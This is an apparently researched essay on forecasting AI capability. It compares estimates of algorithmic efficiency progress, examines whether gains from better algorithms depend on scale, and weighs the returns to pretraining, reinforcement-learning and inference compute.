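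Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is a 10-fold gain a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho goes above 3-fold partly because early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10-fold on tests like GPQA and MATH. The essay also gives a reason to doubt the 10-fold rate, which implies that the recipe for DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as the one for GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two designs look fairly similar. Ho suspects that better training data account for much of the difference, along with a few innovations that help more at larger scale. A direct comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives a lower rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did far better on MMLU.

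The highest estimates are of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Aaron Scher measured it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher took the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average of the lines, using weights Scher chose by judgement, fell about 60-fold a year.

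A commenter objected that the result was driven by two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, arguing that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them. Scher reran the analysis without both models. The weighted figure fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought the weighted figure had changed a lot for the removal of two models, and preferred the median.

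The reply does not answer the wider objection that the method is unstable. At one score threshold, it gave a 30,000-fold yearly improvement from models released within seven months of each other, and still over 3,000-fold without the most influential model. The method also selects for errors, because a model whose compute has been underestimated looks like a new record. Mistaken entries for two models had pushed an early version of the result to 200-fold. A similar calculation by Ho and colleagues gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold. They illustrate the instability with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the improvement would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold.

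Scher's own overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Even if that is right, it is the wrong rate to add to compute growth in a frontier forecast, because developers who are catching up, unlike those at the frontier, can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Interval | What it measures |
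|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | Not given | Pretraining at 10²³ FLOP, extrapolated from small runs |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× | Pretraining loss |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Not given | Cost of running open models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | Time horizon, as a residual |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× across families | Capability index, as a residual |
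| *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | 6.3× | Not given | Judgement from several methods |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | Judgement, including post-training |
| Scher | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%, around 20×) | Catch-up progress |

Averaging these rates wouldn't give a better one, because they cover different periods, stages of training and goals. The residual estimates are the most relevant to a forecast of the frontier time horizon because they use the right measure of capability.

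### What would identify the factor

Disclosure would help most with measurement error. If developers published the training compute of their recent models, including post-training, the flattening of slopes that this error causes would largely disappear. Compute and algorithms would still improve together, so their effects would remain hard to separate. Results for several sizes of model trained with the same recipe, with any distillation declared, would be more useful than the compute of a flagship model alone, because they would extend the comparison within model families to the frontier.

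Controlled training runs would show directly whether the effect of compute can be separated from the effect of better algorithms. A developer would train models with an old recipe and a new one, each at a small and a large compute budget. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.454, the new recipe is 3.5 times as efficient, and the old recipe gives a 10-minute horizon at the small budget.

| | Small budget | Ten times the compute |
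|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 10 minutes | 28 minutes |
| New recipe | 18 minutes | 50 minutes |

Runs in the same row differ only in compute, so comparing them gives the effect of compute with algorithms fixed. Comparing runs in the same column gives the effect of better algorithms at a fixed compute budget. With the fourth run, a forecaster can check whether the return to compute is the same under both recipes instead of assuming it. Training at more than two compute budgets would also show whether the return changes with scale.

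Developers have little commercial reason to pay for the most expensive run, which uses the old recipe at the large budget, so existing experiments are small. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the paper extrapolates, and measured loss instead of a capability such as the time horizon. Epoch AI calls for similar experiments at larger scales, and Cunningham and colleagues ask developers for efficiency estimates at several scales.

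Whitfill suggests that anyone who can't run experiments look for something that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting the quality of its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify if it delayed a large training run but didn't affect research on algorithms. In practice, a chip shortage would probably also slow the experiments needed to find better algorithms.

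## Do better algorithms and more compute earn the same return?

When we multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, we assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a new method halves the compute needed for a small model, it must also halve the compute needed for a model a million times larger. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, such a method moves the whole line to the left without changing its slope. The method is worth one doubling of compute at every scale, so one conversion factor works for both compute and algorithms. But the new line could be steeper or flatter than the old one, as Anson Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI.

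### A gain that depends on scale

Researchers call the compute that a method saves its compute-equivalent gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT treat this gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number:

**performance of the new method with compute C / f(C) = performance of the old method with compute C**

A method is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f(C) varies. The usual definition of effective compute works for scale-invariant methods.

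Suppose two methods give the same 10-minute time horizon at some starting budget, and n is the number of doublings of compute above that budget:

**old method: horizon = 10 minutes × 2^(0.30n)**

**new method: horizon = 10 minutes × 2^(0.45n)**

| Doublings of compute (n) | Horizon, old method | Horizon, new method | Doublings the old method needs to match | Value of the new method, in doublings |
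|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 minutes | 35 minutes | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 53 minutes | 2 hours | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 hours | 7 hours | 18 | 6 |

The invention is the same in every row, but its value rises from nothing to six doublings, or 64-fold.

Suppose a developer adopts the new method at the start, doubles its compute twice a year for six years, and invents nothing else. A forecaster who uses the old method as the baseline sees algorithmic efficiency grow by one doubling a year and calculates 0.30 × (2 + 1), or 0.9 doublings of horizon a year. A forecaster who uses the new method as the baseline sees no algorithmic progress and calculates 0.45 × 2, which is also 0.9. Their forecasts differ only when compute stops growing. The first forecaster then expects the horizon to double every 40 months, but it stops growing. Combining the new method's factor with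 the old baseline's efficiency growth would give 1.35 doublings a year, which is too high by half even if compute keeps growing.

### What the experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that almost all current language models use. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

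| Component | Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps signals in the network at a stable size | Post-RMSNorm to pre-RMSNorm | 1.87× |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common versions | Under 1.05× |

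They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, a saving of 3.0 doublings. If the separate gains had multiplied, it would have needed 21.7 times less, a saving of 4.4 doublings. Four of the changes made since 2017 gave a combined gain of 1.33×, while the product of their separate gains was 3.55×.

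Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component hurts performance more in a modern network than in the network designed around it. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since comparing individual training curves instead of fitted lines raises the 1.33× figure to 2.7× and lowers the 7.9× figure to 5.9×. Still, a forecaster who adds up the doublings reported in separate papers is likely to overestimate their combined effect.

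To see how the gains vary with scale, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They also trained a "retro" Transformer with the four newer components removed. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best result at each level of compute.

| Model | Exponent | Reducible loss removed per doubling |
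|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 6.2% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 6.0% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 4.5% |

All three returns are below the 10 to 12% from the Chinchilla fits, which used different data and a different tokenizer. The difference between the rows matters more here. To get within 3.4 of the loss floor, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. (This is the same measurement as the combined gain of 7.9×, because 5.3 minus 1.9 is 3.4.) To get within 2.5, it needs 29 times as much. The 29× involves some extrapolation, because the fitted line puts the LSTM's compute at that point near 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and its largest run used only about 10¹⁷.

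Switching from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's also saves more compute as budgets grow beyond the scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from the original Chinchilla constants gives a saving of 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. These are the savings available to a developer who had followed Kaplan's recipe, and Gundlach and colleagues don't know how many did.

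They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from an LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's split cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's split cuts it by another factor of 3.7. The scale-invariant changes contribute a further factor of 2.6, most of which is an estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total is about 3,360×, or 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of those doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20×, or 4.3 doublings.

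### Progress relative to what?

If most gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods and ever more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers.

Steve Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In it, the field switches to Transformers in 2018 and makes no other algorithmic change until 2025, but the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold because models get larger. An analyst could report that algorithms improved by 39% a year, even though they stayed the same after the switch.

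One commenter doubted that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Byrnes was criticizing, contained this mistake, because it included many models from after 2018. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the commenter argued, the regression should have found no progress. That argument works if the regression could estimate a separate slope for Transformers. If it gives LSTMs and Transformers one shared slope, it underestimates the return to compute for Transformers and can attribute the rest of their improvement to release date. Date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the regression can't easily correct this error. Ho, the study's first author, largely accepts that this could have happened.

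### How strong is the evidence for scale dependence?

The 3,360× total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to about 36,000×, or 9 to 15 doublings. The scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. Ho objects more broadly that the way gains depend on scale might itself change over an extrapolation of five orders of magnitude.

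A badly tuned baseline can also make a new method look better at some sizes than at others. Research on optimizers shows how easily this happens. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), newer optimizers ran at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes such declines largely to settings that were not adjusted properly as models grew. A modified optimizer in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) kept a 20 to 30% advantage at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with longer training. Poor tuning is especially likely with LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.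 Better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the main result.

The same experiments also provide evidence for the usual assumption. Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW had nearly the same exponent, and so did the modern and retro Transformers. The small gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the gain over six orders of magnitude, but replacing LSTMs has a much larger effect. If innovations since 2017 are mostly of this kind, treating algorithms as extra compute is a reasonable approximation for recent models.

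Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found savings much larger than 2×, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the savings grow with compute.

No one has settled the question with frontier models. If better algorithms made the line steeper, capability at a fixed compute budget should improve faster at large budgets than at small ones. Ho and colleagues (2025) measured this improvement at 19 overlapping levels of compute and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, with no clear trend. Each estimate came from only 3 to 10 models, and they concluded that they had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

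### Data, post-training and the rest

Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training datasets, which may matter more than any component they tested. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued from experience, without detailed evidence, that forecasters should treat data as a third term beside compute and algorithms.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The separate gains overstate the total, as they do for the Transformer's components. Multiplied together they give 44×, but Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six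 years.

Better data may also help less at larger scales. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little spare capacity for low-quality text, while large ones can train on it and still learn from the rest. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the data was best. An innovation like this flattens the line, so testing it on small models would overestimate its value at the frontier.

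Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five kinds:

- **The core learning algorithm.** Byrnes guesses that improvements here have saved about 10× since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.
- **Long inputs.** New techniques let models handle much longer texts, but Byrnes could not put a number on the gain.
- **Fitting training to the hardware.** This work has a ceiling, because chips can't run at more than 100% of their capacity.
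- **Better data**, including data produced by stronger models.
- **New kinds of training and use**, such as reinforcement learning and reasoning at length, which Byrnes thinks do not translate well into efficiency.

The third kind creates a risk of double counting. If a developer buys more chips, sees them run less efficiently together, and then restores their old efficiency, the extra computation is already counted in the training compute. According to one commenter's figures, large training runs between 2019 and 2025 achieved 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no steady rise. This supports the view that engineers have mostly been offsetting the efficiency lost as clusters grow.

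As a check on this account, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small model that came seven years after GPT-2 and matches it at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, hardware-specific engineering 2.5× and better data 8×. Only the better algorithms and better data clearly reduce the number of operations needed, and together they give a 40× gain in algorithmic efficiency at GPT-2's level.

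Another commenter argued that post-training should count as efficiency because it can let a small model match a larger one that hasn't had it. Post-training does fit the definition of algorithmic efficiency used for effective compute, but the gain from it need not be the same at every scale. Forethought expects gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, since a model must already succeed at some tasks before developers can reward its successes. No one has measured how the gain changes with compute. A different commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. A member of the team replied that many of the missing innovations were outside the paper's scope because it covered only the period to mid-2023.

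The second commenter also pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag scores, and saw no obvious algorithmic reason for the gap. Byrnes suggested that the gap came from Gopher's training data, which included about 20 times as much text from books. If so, a forecaster who compared these models without accounting for their data would wrongly attribute the tenfold gap to algorithms.

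### When one factor is enough

Cunningham and colleagues use one slope for both compute and algorithms, and they state that this is valid only if algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. Their extreme counterexample is

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as T is larger than A, doubling either one doubles capability. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, while doubling compute quadruples capability until T catches up with A. A study of how capability rises with compute would then say nothing about the return to algorithms.

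They also warn that future innovations may not depend on scale as past ones did. Developers who expected to keep adding compute had good reason to look for methods that worked best in large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that got more out of a fixed amount, as academic researchers with little compute already do.

A forecaster can still use a single factor by measuring each algorithmic gain at the budget where developers will use it. In the worked example, the new method is worth four doublings of compute once compute has doubled eight times. At the old method's factor of 0.30, those four doublings lengthen the horizon 2.3-fold, from 53 minutes to 2 hours. Errors arise when a forecaster measures a gain at one scale and applies it at another. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold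 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. A developer who tested such an innovation at a thousandth of the full budget would underestimate its compute saving about 15-fold.

The factor and the rate of algorithmic progress also need the same baseline. The elasticity of 0.454 comes from Llama and Qwen models, which are all Transformers, so it already includes the Transformer's steeper slope. The estimate that compute requirements halve every eight months covers progress since 2012 and probably includes the growing gap between Transformers and LSTMs. Combining the two would count part of the Transformer's advantage twice. Whitfill and colleagues' residual rate largely avoids this problem because METR's trend starts with GPT-2, which was also a Transformer.

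A future innovation that made the line steeper would change the conversion factor. Going by the measured exponents, each doubling of compute reduces the logarithm of reducible loss by about 39% more with Transformers than with LSTMs. A forecaster who recorded a similar innovation only as a one-time gain in efficiency would underestimate the effect of every later doubling.

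## Does compute spent on reinforcement learning or at run time count the same?

Nearly all estimates of the conversion factor relate capability to pretraining compute. The Llama and Qwen families used to estimate the elasticity of 0.454 date from 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on graded attempts at problems, and on inference, which is running the model to answer questions. The evidence so far suggests that doubling RL or inference compute adds less capability than doubling pretraining compute, though estimates of how much less are rough.

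### How each kind of compute raises capability

In pretraining, a model learns from every token it predicts. In RL, it writes a complete attempt at a problem, often thousands of tokens long, and a checker gives the result a single grade. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that RL therefore gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

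Most RL compute goes into generating the model's attempts at problems. A typical run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 64 of its 80 GPUs to generate answers and 16 to update the model. Many attempts are discarded, but a count of RL compute should include them. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model first makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the developers drop the problem if none of them succeed or more than 80% do. The remaining problems get the full 128 attempts.

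Inference compute helps because a model that writes a long chain of thought can work in steps, check them and start again. RL teaches the model to use those extra steps productively. Ord compared a base model with the reasoning model made from it and found that RL raised the score somewhat at a fixed answer length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

RL can also replace some run-time compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. It became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but on several mathematics tests the original model solved more problems when both had 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model used fewer approaches, an average of 2.66 per question compared with 3.24 for the original. On those tests, RL mainly helped the model solve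 in one attempt problems that the original could already solve in many. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

### Returns to RL compute

The most detailed public measurements come from Khatri and colleagues, whose experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). They fitted the success rate on held-out mathematics problems with a saturating curve:

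**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, and C is RL compute. At C = C_mid, the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, which imply these returns:

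| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of possible gain achieved | Added by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28.0% | 17.3 points |
| 12,500 | 55.8% | 27.8 points |
| 25,000 | 80.4% | 24.6 points |
| 50,000 | 93.0% | 12.6 points |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 4.7 points |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 99.3% | 1.6 points |

A forecaster who measured the gain from doubling compute from 12,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours, and assumed each of the next two doublings would add the same amount, would predict 130% of the possible improvement.

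The estimated ceiling on the success rate depends on the formula and on the training setup. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 100%, although the success rate was levelling off near 65%. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, but the model then needed more than four times the compute to get halfway to its ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the training recipe, but made little difference to the same model in the finished version. Repeat runs suggest an error of about 2 percentage points in any of these ceilings.

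Developers' curves look straighter. Microsoft AI reports gains proportional to the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of RL steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern on its training problems, with smooth gains on held-out ones. These curves are weak evidence that each doubling of compute brings a constant gain. Meta plots its gains against steps, and a step uses more compute when answers are longer. Microsoft AI raised its limit on answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training. It also switched to newer pretrained models partway through its science and mathematics run, so better pretraining accounts for some of the gains.

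A straight line and a saturating curve can fit the same early data, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. They then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. Both fits were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics. A good fit over one doubling of compute therefore doesn't justify extrapolating over ten doublings.

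### Better pretraining raises the return to RL

Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, with the same recipe. Its ceiling was 0.710, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. The gain from doubling RL compute therefore depends on the starting model.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this in chess, where they could vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on puzzles with known solutions. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster as RL compute grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

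The best split of compute between pretraining and RL changed with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the RL share that gave the best first-attempt score rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. At small budgets the model was too weak to learn much from RL, and at larger ones further pretraining added less. When the models had 16 attempts per puzzle, RL helped less, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. These are small models playing one game, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models. But the results give a reason to doubt any estimate that assumes a fixed return to RL regardless of pretraining.

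### Exchange rates between kinds of compute

Ord estimated the relative returns from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. In log-odds, the gains are 0.21 per doubling of RL compute and 0.42 per doubling of inference compute. A later OpenAI chart gives a similar figure for RL, 0.23 per doubling, based on a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Ord concludes that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain.

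To bring in pretraining, Ord uses two older estimates of the trade-off, one by Jones in 2021 and one from Epoch AI, where Villalobos and Atkinson studied the question in 2023. Ord reads both as implying that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Combining the two steps gives these rates:

| Kind of compute | Increase needed for the same gain | Value of one doubling (pretraining = 1) |
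|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100-fold | 1 |
| Inference | 1,000-fold | 0.67 |
| RL | 1,000,000-fold | 0.33 |

The last row is the least certain, because it multiplies an estimate from before reasoning models by slopes read off charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that better RL methods can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method, though at much smaller scales than o1. If frontier developers had achieved a similar improvement, a doubling of RL compute would be worth about 0.67 instead of 0.33, and the million-fold increase in the table would shrink to 1,000-fold.

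Performance rose by about one standard deviation of human skill at each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3, which suggests a higher return. Redwood Research specifies that the tenfold steps between these models are in effective compute spent on RL, so some of the gain may come from better RL methods. GPT-4's exam results implied about the same return to overall effective compute, so at face value a doubling of RL was worth as much as a doubling of pretraining, three times Ord's rate. The tests probably explain much of the difference, because contest mathematics and programming have answers that software can check, which makes them ideal for RL, while the exams covered broader skills.

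Even on suitable tasks, the gain cannot be meaningfully expressed per doubling of total training compute. Ord illustrates this with the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, which he suggests might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. A gain of one standard deviation from that increase would be 0.3 standard deviations per doubling of RL compute but 8 per doubling of total training compute.

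No single exchange rate between training and inference compute holds for every task. Epoch AI notes that RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference. The rate also changes as models learn to reason more concisely. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December.

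### When longer answers look like better training

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test, and its successor has four times the training compute. At the rates above, doubling inference compute adds 0.42 to the log-odds of success, and doubling training compute adds 0.63.

| Model and setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Old model | 20% |
| New model, same answer length | 47% |
| New model, answers ten times as long | 78% |

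An analyst who sees only the first and last scores would calculate a gain of 1.32 in log-odds per doubling of training compute, twice the true figure. The longer answers raised the score by the same amount as 2.2 further doublings of training compute would have. Extrapolating the inflated figure assumes that answers will keep getting ten times longer with every fourfold increase in training compute.

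Models are compared more fairly at several run-time budgets than at a single answer length, because the scores show both the improvement at fixed length and how much each model gains from a larger budget. A single short limit can underrate the new model if its training taught it to use longer answers well.

Larger models use more compute even when their answers are the same length, because generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. Redwood Research estimates that using ten times the training compute normally raises run-time compute about threefold, because developers enlarge the model and the dataset together. The elasticity of 0.454 therefore already includes the effect of larger models' extra computation per token.

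### When RL grows a hundredfold but total compute only doubles

RL at first used a very small share of training compute, so developers could scale it up without adding much to the total. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that RL for Grok 4 used about as much compute as pretraining.

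Suppose a developer spends 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL, then raises RL to 99 while keeping pretraining fixed. RL compute grows 99-fold, or 6.6 doublings, and rises from 1% to 50% of the total, but total compute only roughly doubles, from 100 to 198 units. If the time horizon has an elasticity of 0.454 with respect to pretraining compute and a third of that, 0.151, with respect to RL compute, in line with Ord's rates, this increase in RL doubles the horizon.

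Dividing that gain by the growth in total compute gives a conversion factor of 1.02, more than twice the elasticity for pretraining. An analyst who counts only pretraining cannot calculate a factor, because the horizon lengthens with no growth in compute. The table shows how the result changes with the mix. The last two rows start from 99 units of each kind of compute.

| Change in training compute | Growth in total (doublings) | Growth in horizon (doublings) | Factor from the total | Factor from pretraining alone |
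|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL rises from 1 to 99 units, pretraining stays at 99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | Undefined |
| RL rises from 1 to 198, pretraining from 99 to 198 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| Later, both double | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Later, RL alone grows another 100-fold | 5.66 | 1.01 | 0.18 | Undefined |

The elasticities are the same in every row, but the factor calculated from total compute ranges from 0.18 to 1.02. The top two rows resemble the early period of reasoning models, when progress on both the ECI and the time horizon sped up. Someone who measured 1.02 then and expected total compute to grow another 50-fold would forecast a horizon 54 times as long. Under the assumptions here, the horizon would be 11 times as long if the developer kept the shares equal and twice as long if all the new compute went to RL.

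Growth in RL spending can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. An analyst who applies the correct pretraining elasticity to total compute in the first row would expect only 0.45 doublings of horizon and attribute the rest to a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency. If the analyst counts only pretraining compute, the supposed gain rises to 4.6-fold. Inventing a productive way to use RL did improve methods, but much of this apparent gain comes from the developer spending more on RL. Once RL takes up half the budget, the developer can't repeat that part of the gain for the same money.

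A forecaster can avoid these errors by giving each kind of compute its own term:

**capability growth = pretraining factor × (pretraining growth + algorithmic growth) + RL factor × RL growth + inference factor × inference growth**

Algorithmic growth here means better pretraining methods, so improvements in RL or inference methods would need their own terms. The equation also treats the factors as constant, although the chess experiments suggest the RL factor rises with pretraining.

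The term for algorithmic progress has to match this division. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss. It fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure leaves out gains from RL and longer reasoning, so a forecaster can add separate terms for them without counting those gains twice. A residual estimate based on the time horizon already includes them, so adding separate terms would count them again.

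## Has the return stayed the same across model generations?

In the example where RL spending grew a hundredfold, the factor calculated from total compute ranged from 0.18 to 1.02 even though every elasticity stayed fixed. A change in the measured factor therefore doesn't prove that the return to compute has changed. Some forecasters treat the return as constant, so that the time horizon follows a power law and each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Others think the return is falling, so that each doubling multiplies the horizon by less than the one before. Still others expect the return to rise because they think horizons get easier to extend as they get longer.

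All three cases in the table start from an elasticity of 0.454, which can fall or rise by about 3.5% with each doubling of effective compute. The entries are multiples of the starting horizon.

| Doublings of effective compute | Falling return | Constant return | Rising return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2× | 4.8× | 5.6× |
| 10 | 14× | 23× | 43× |
| 20 | 94× | 540× | 8,800× |

At the running example's pace, five doublings take 16 months and twenty take a little over five years. The highest and lowest multiples differ by about 30% after five doublings, which is less than the uncertainty in most single horizon measurements, and by a factor of more than 90 after twenty. A curve that greatly changes a long forecast can therefore be very hard to detect in a year or two of data.

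### The case for a constant return

Whitfill and colleagues argue from past trends that the return has stayed constant. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon grew exponentially, and so did the compute that developers spent on research and training. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute for experiments, so effective compute also grows at a steady rate. The elasticity is the growth rate of the horizon divided by the growth rate of effective compute, so it is constant too. Only a power law has a constant elasticity at every scale.

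The argument depends on a steady horizon trend, and that trend has since steepened. If horizon growth speeds up while compute growth doesn't, the same reasoning implies that the elasticity rose or that research became more productive.

The measurements of Llama and Qwen models support a power law more directly, since a straight line fits them reasonably well across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. But both families date from 2024, so the fit is weak evidence about later generations.

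Cunningham and colleagues also guess that the return stays nearly constant as algorithms improve. They call the rate at which the elasticity changes a superelasticity, and their best guess is that it is close to zero, because plots of capability against the logarithm of compute have looked nearly straight over many orders of magnitude. The rate matters because a falling elasticity could stop AI progress from accelerating even if algorithms kept getting better faster. They know of no direct estimate, and they ask for data from after 2024 that could show the curvature as well as the slope. Their guess also depends on algorithmic gains being the same at every scale, an assumption they question.

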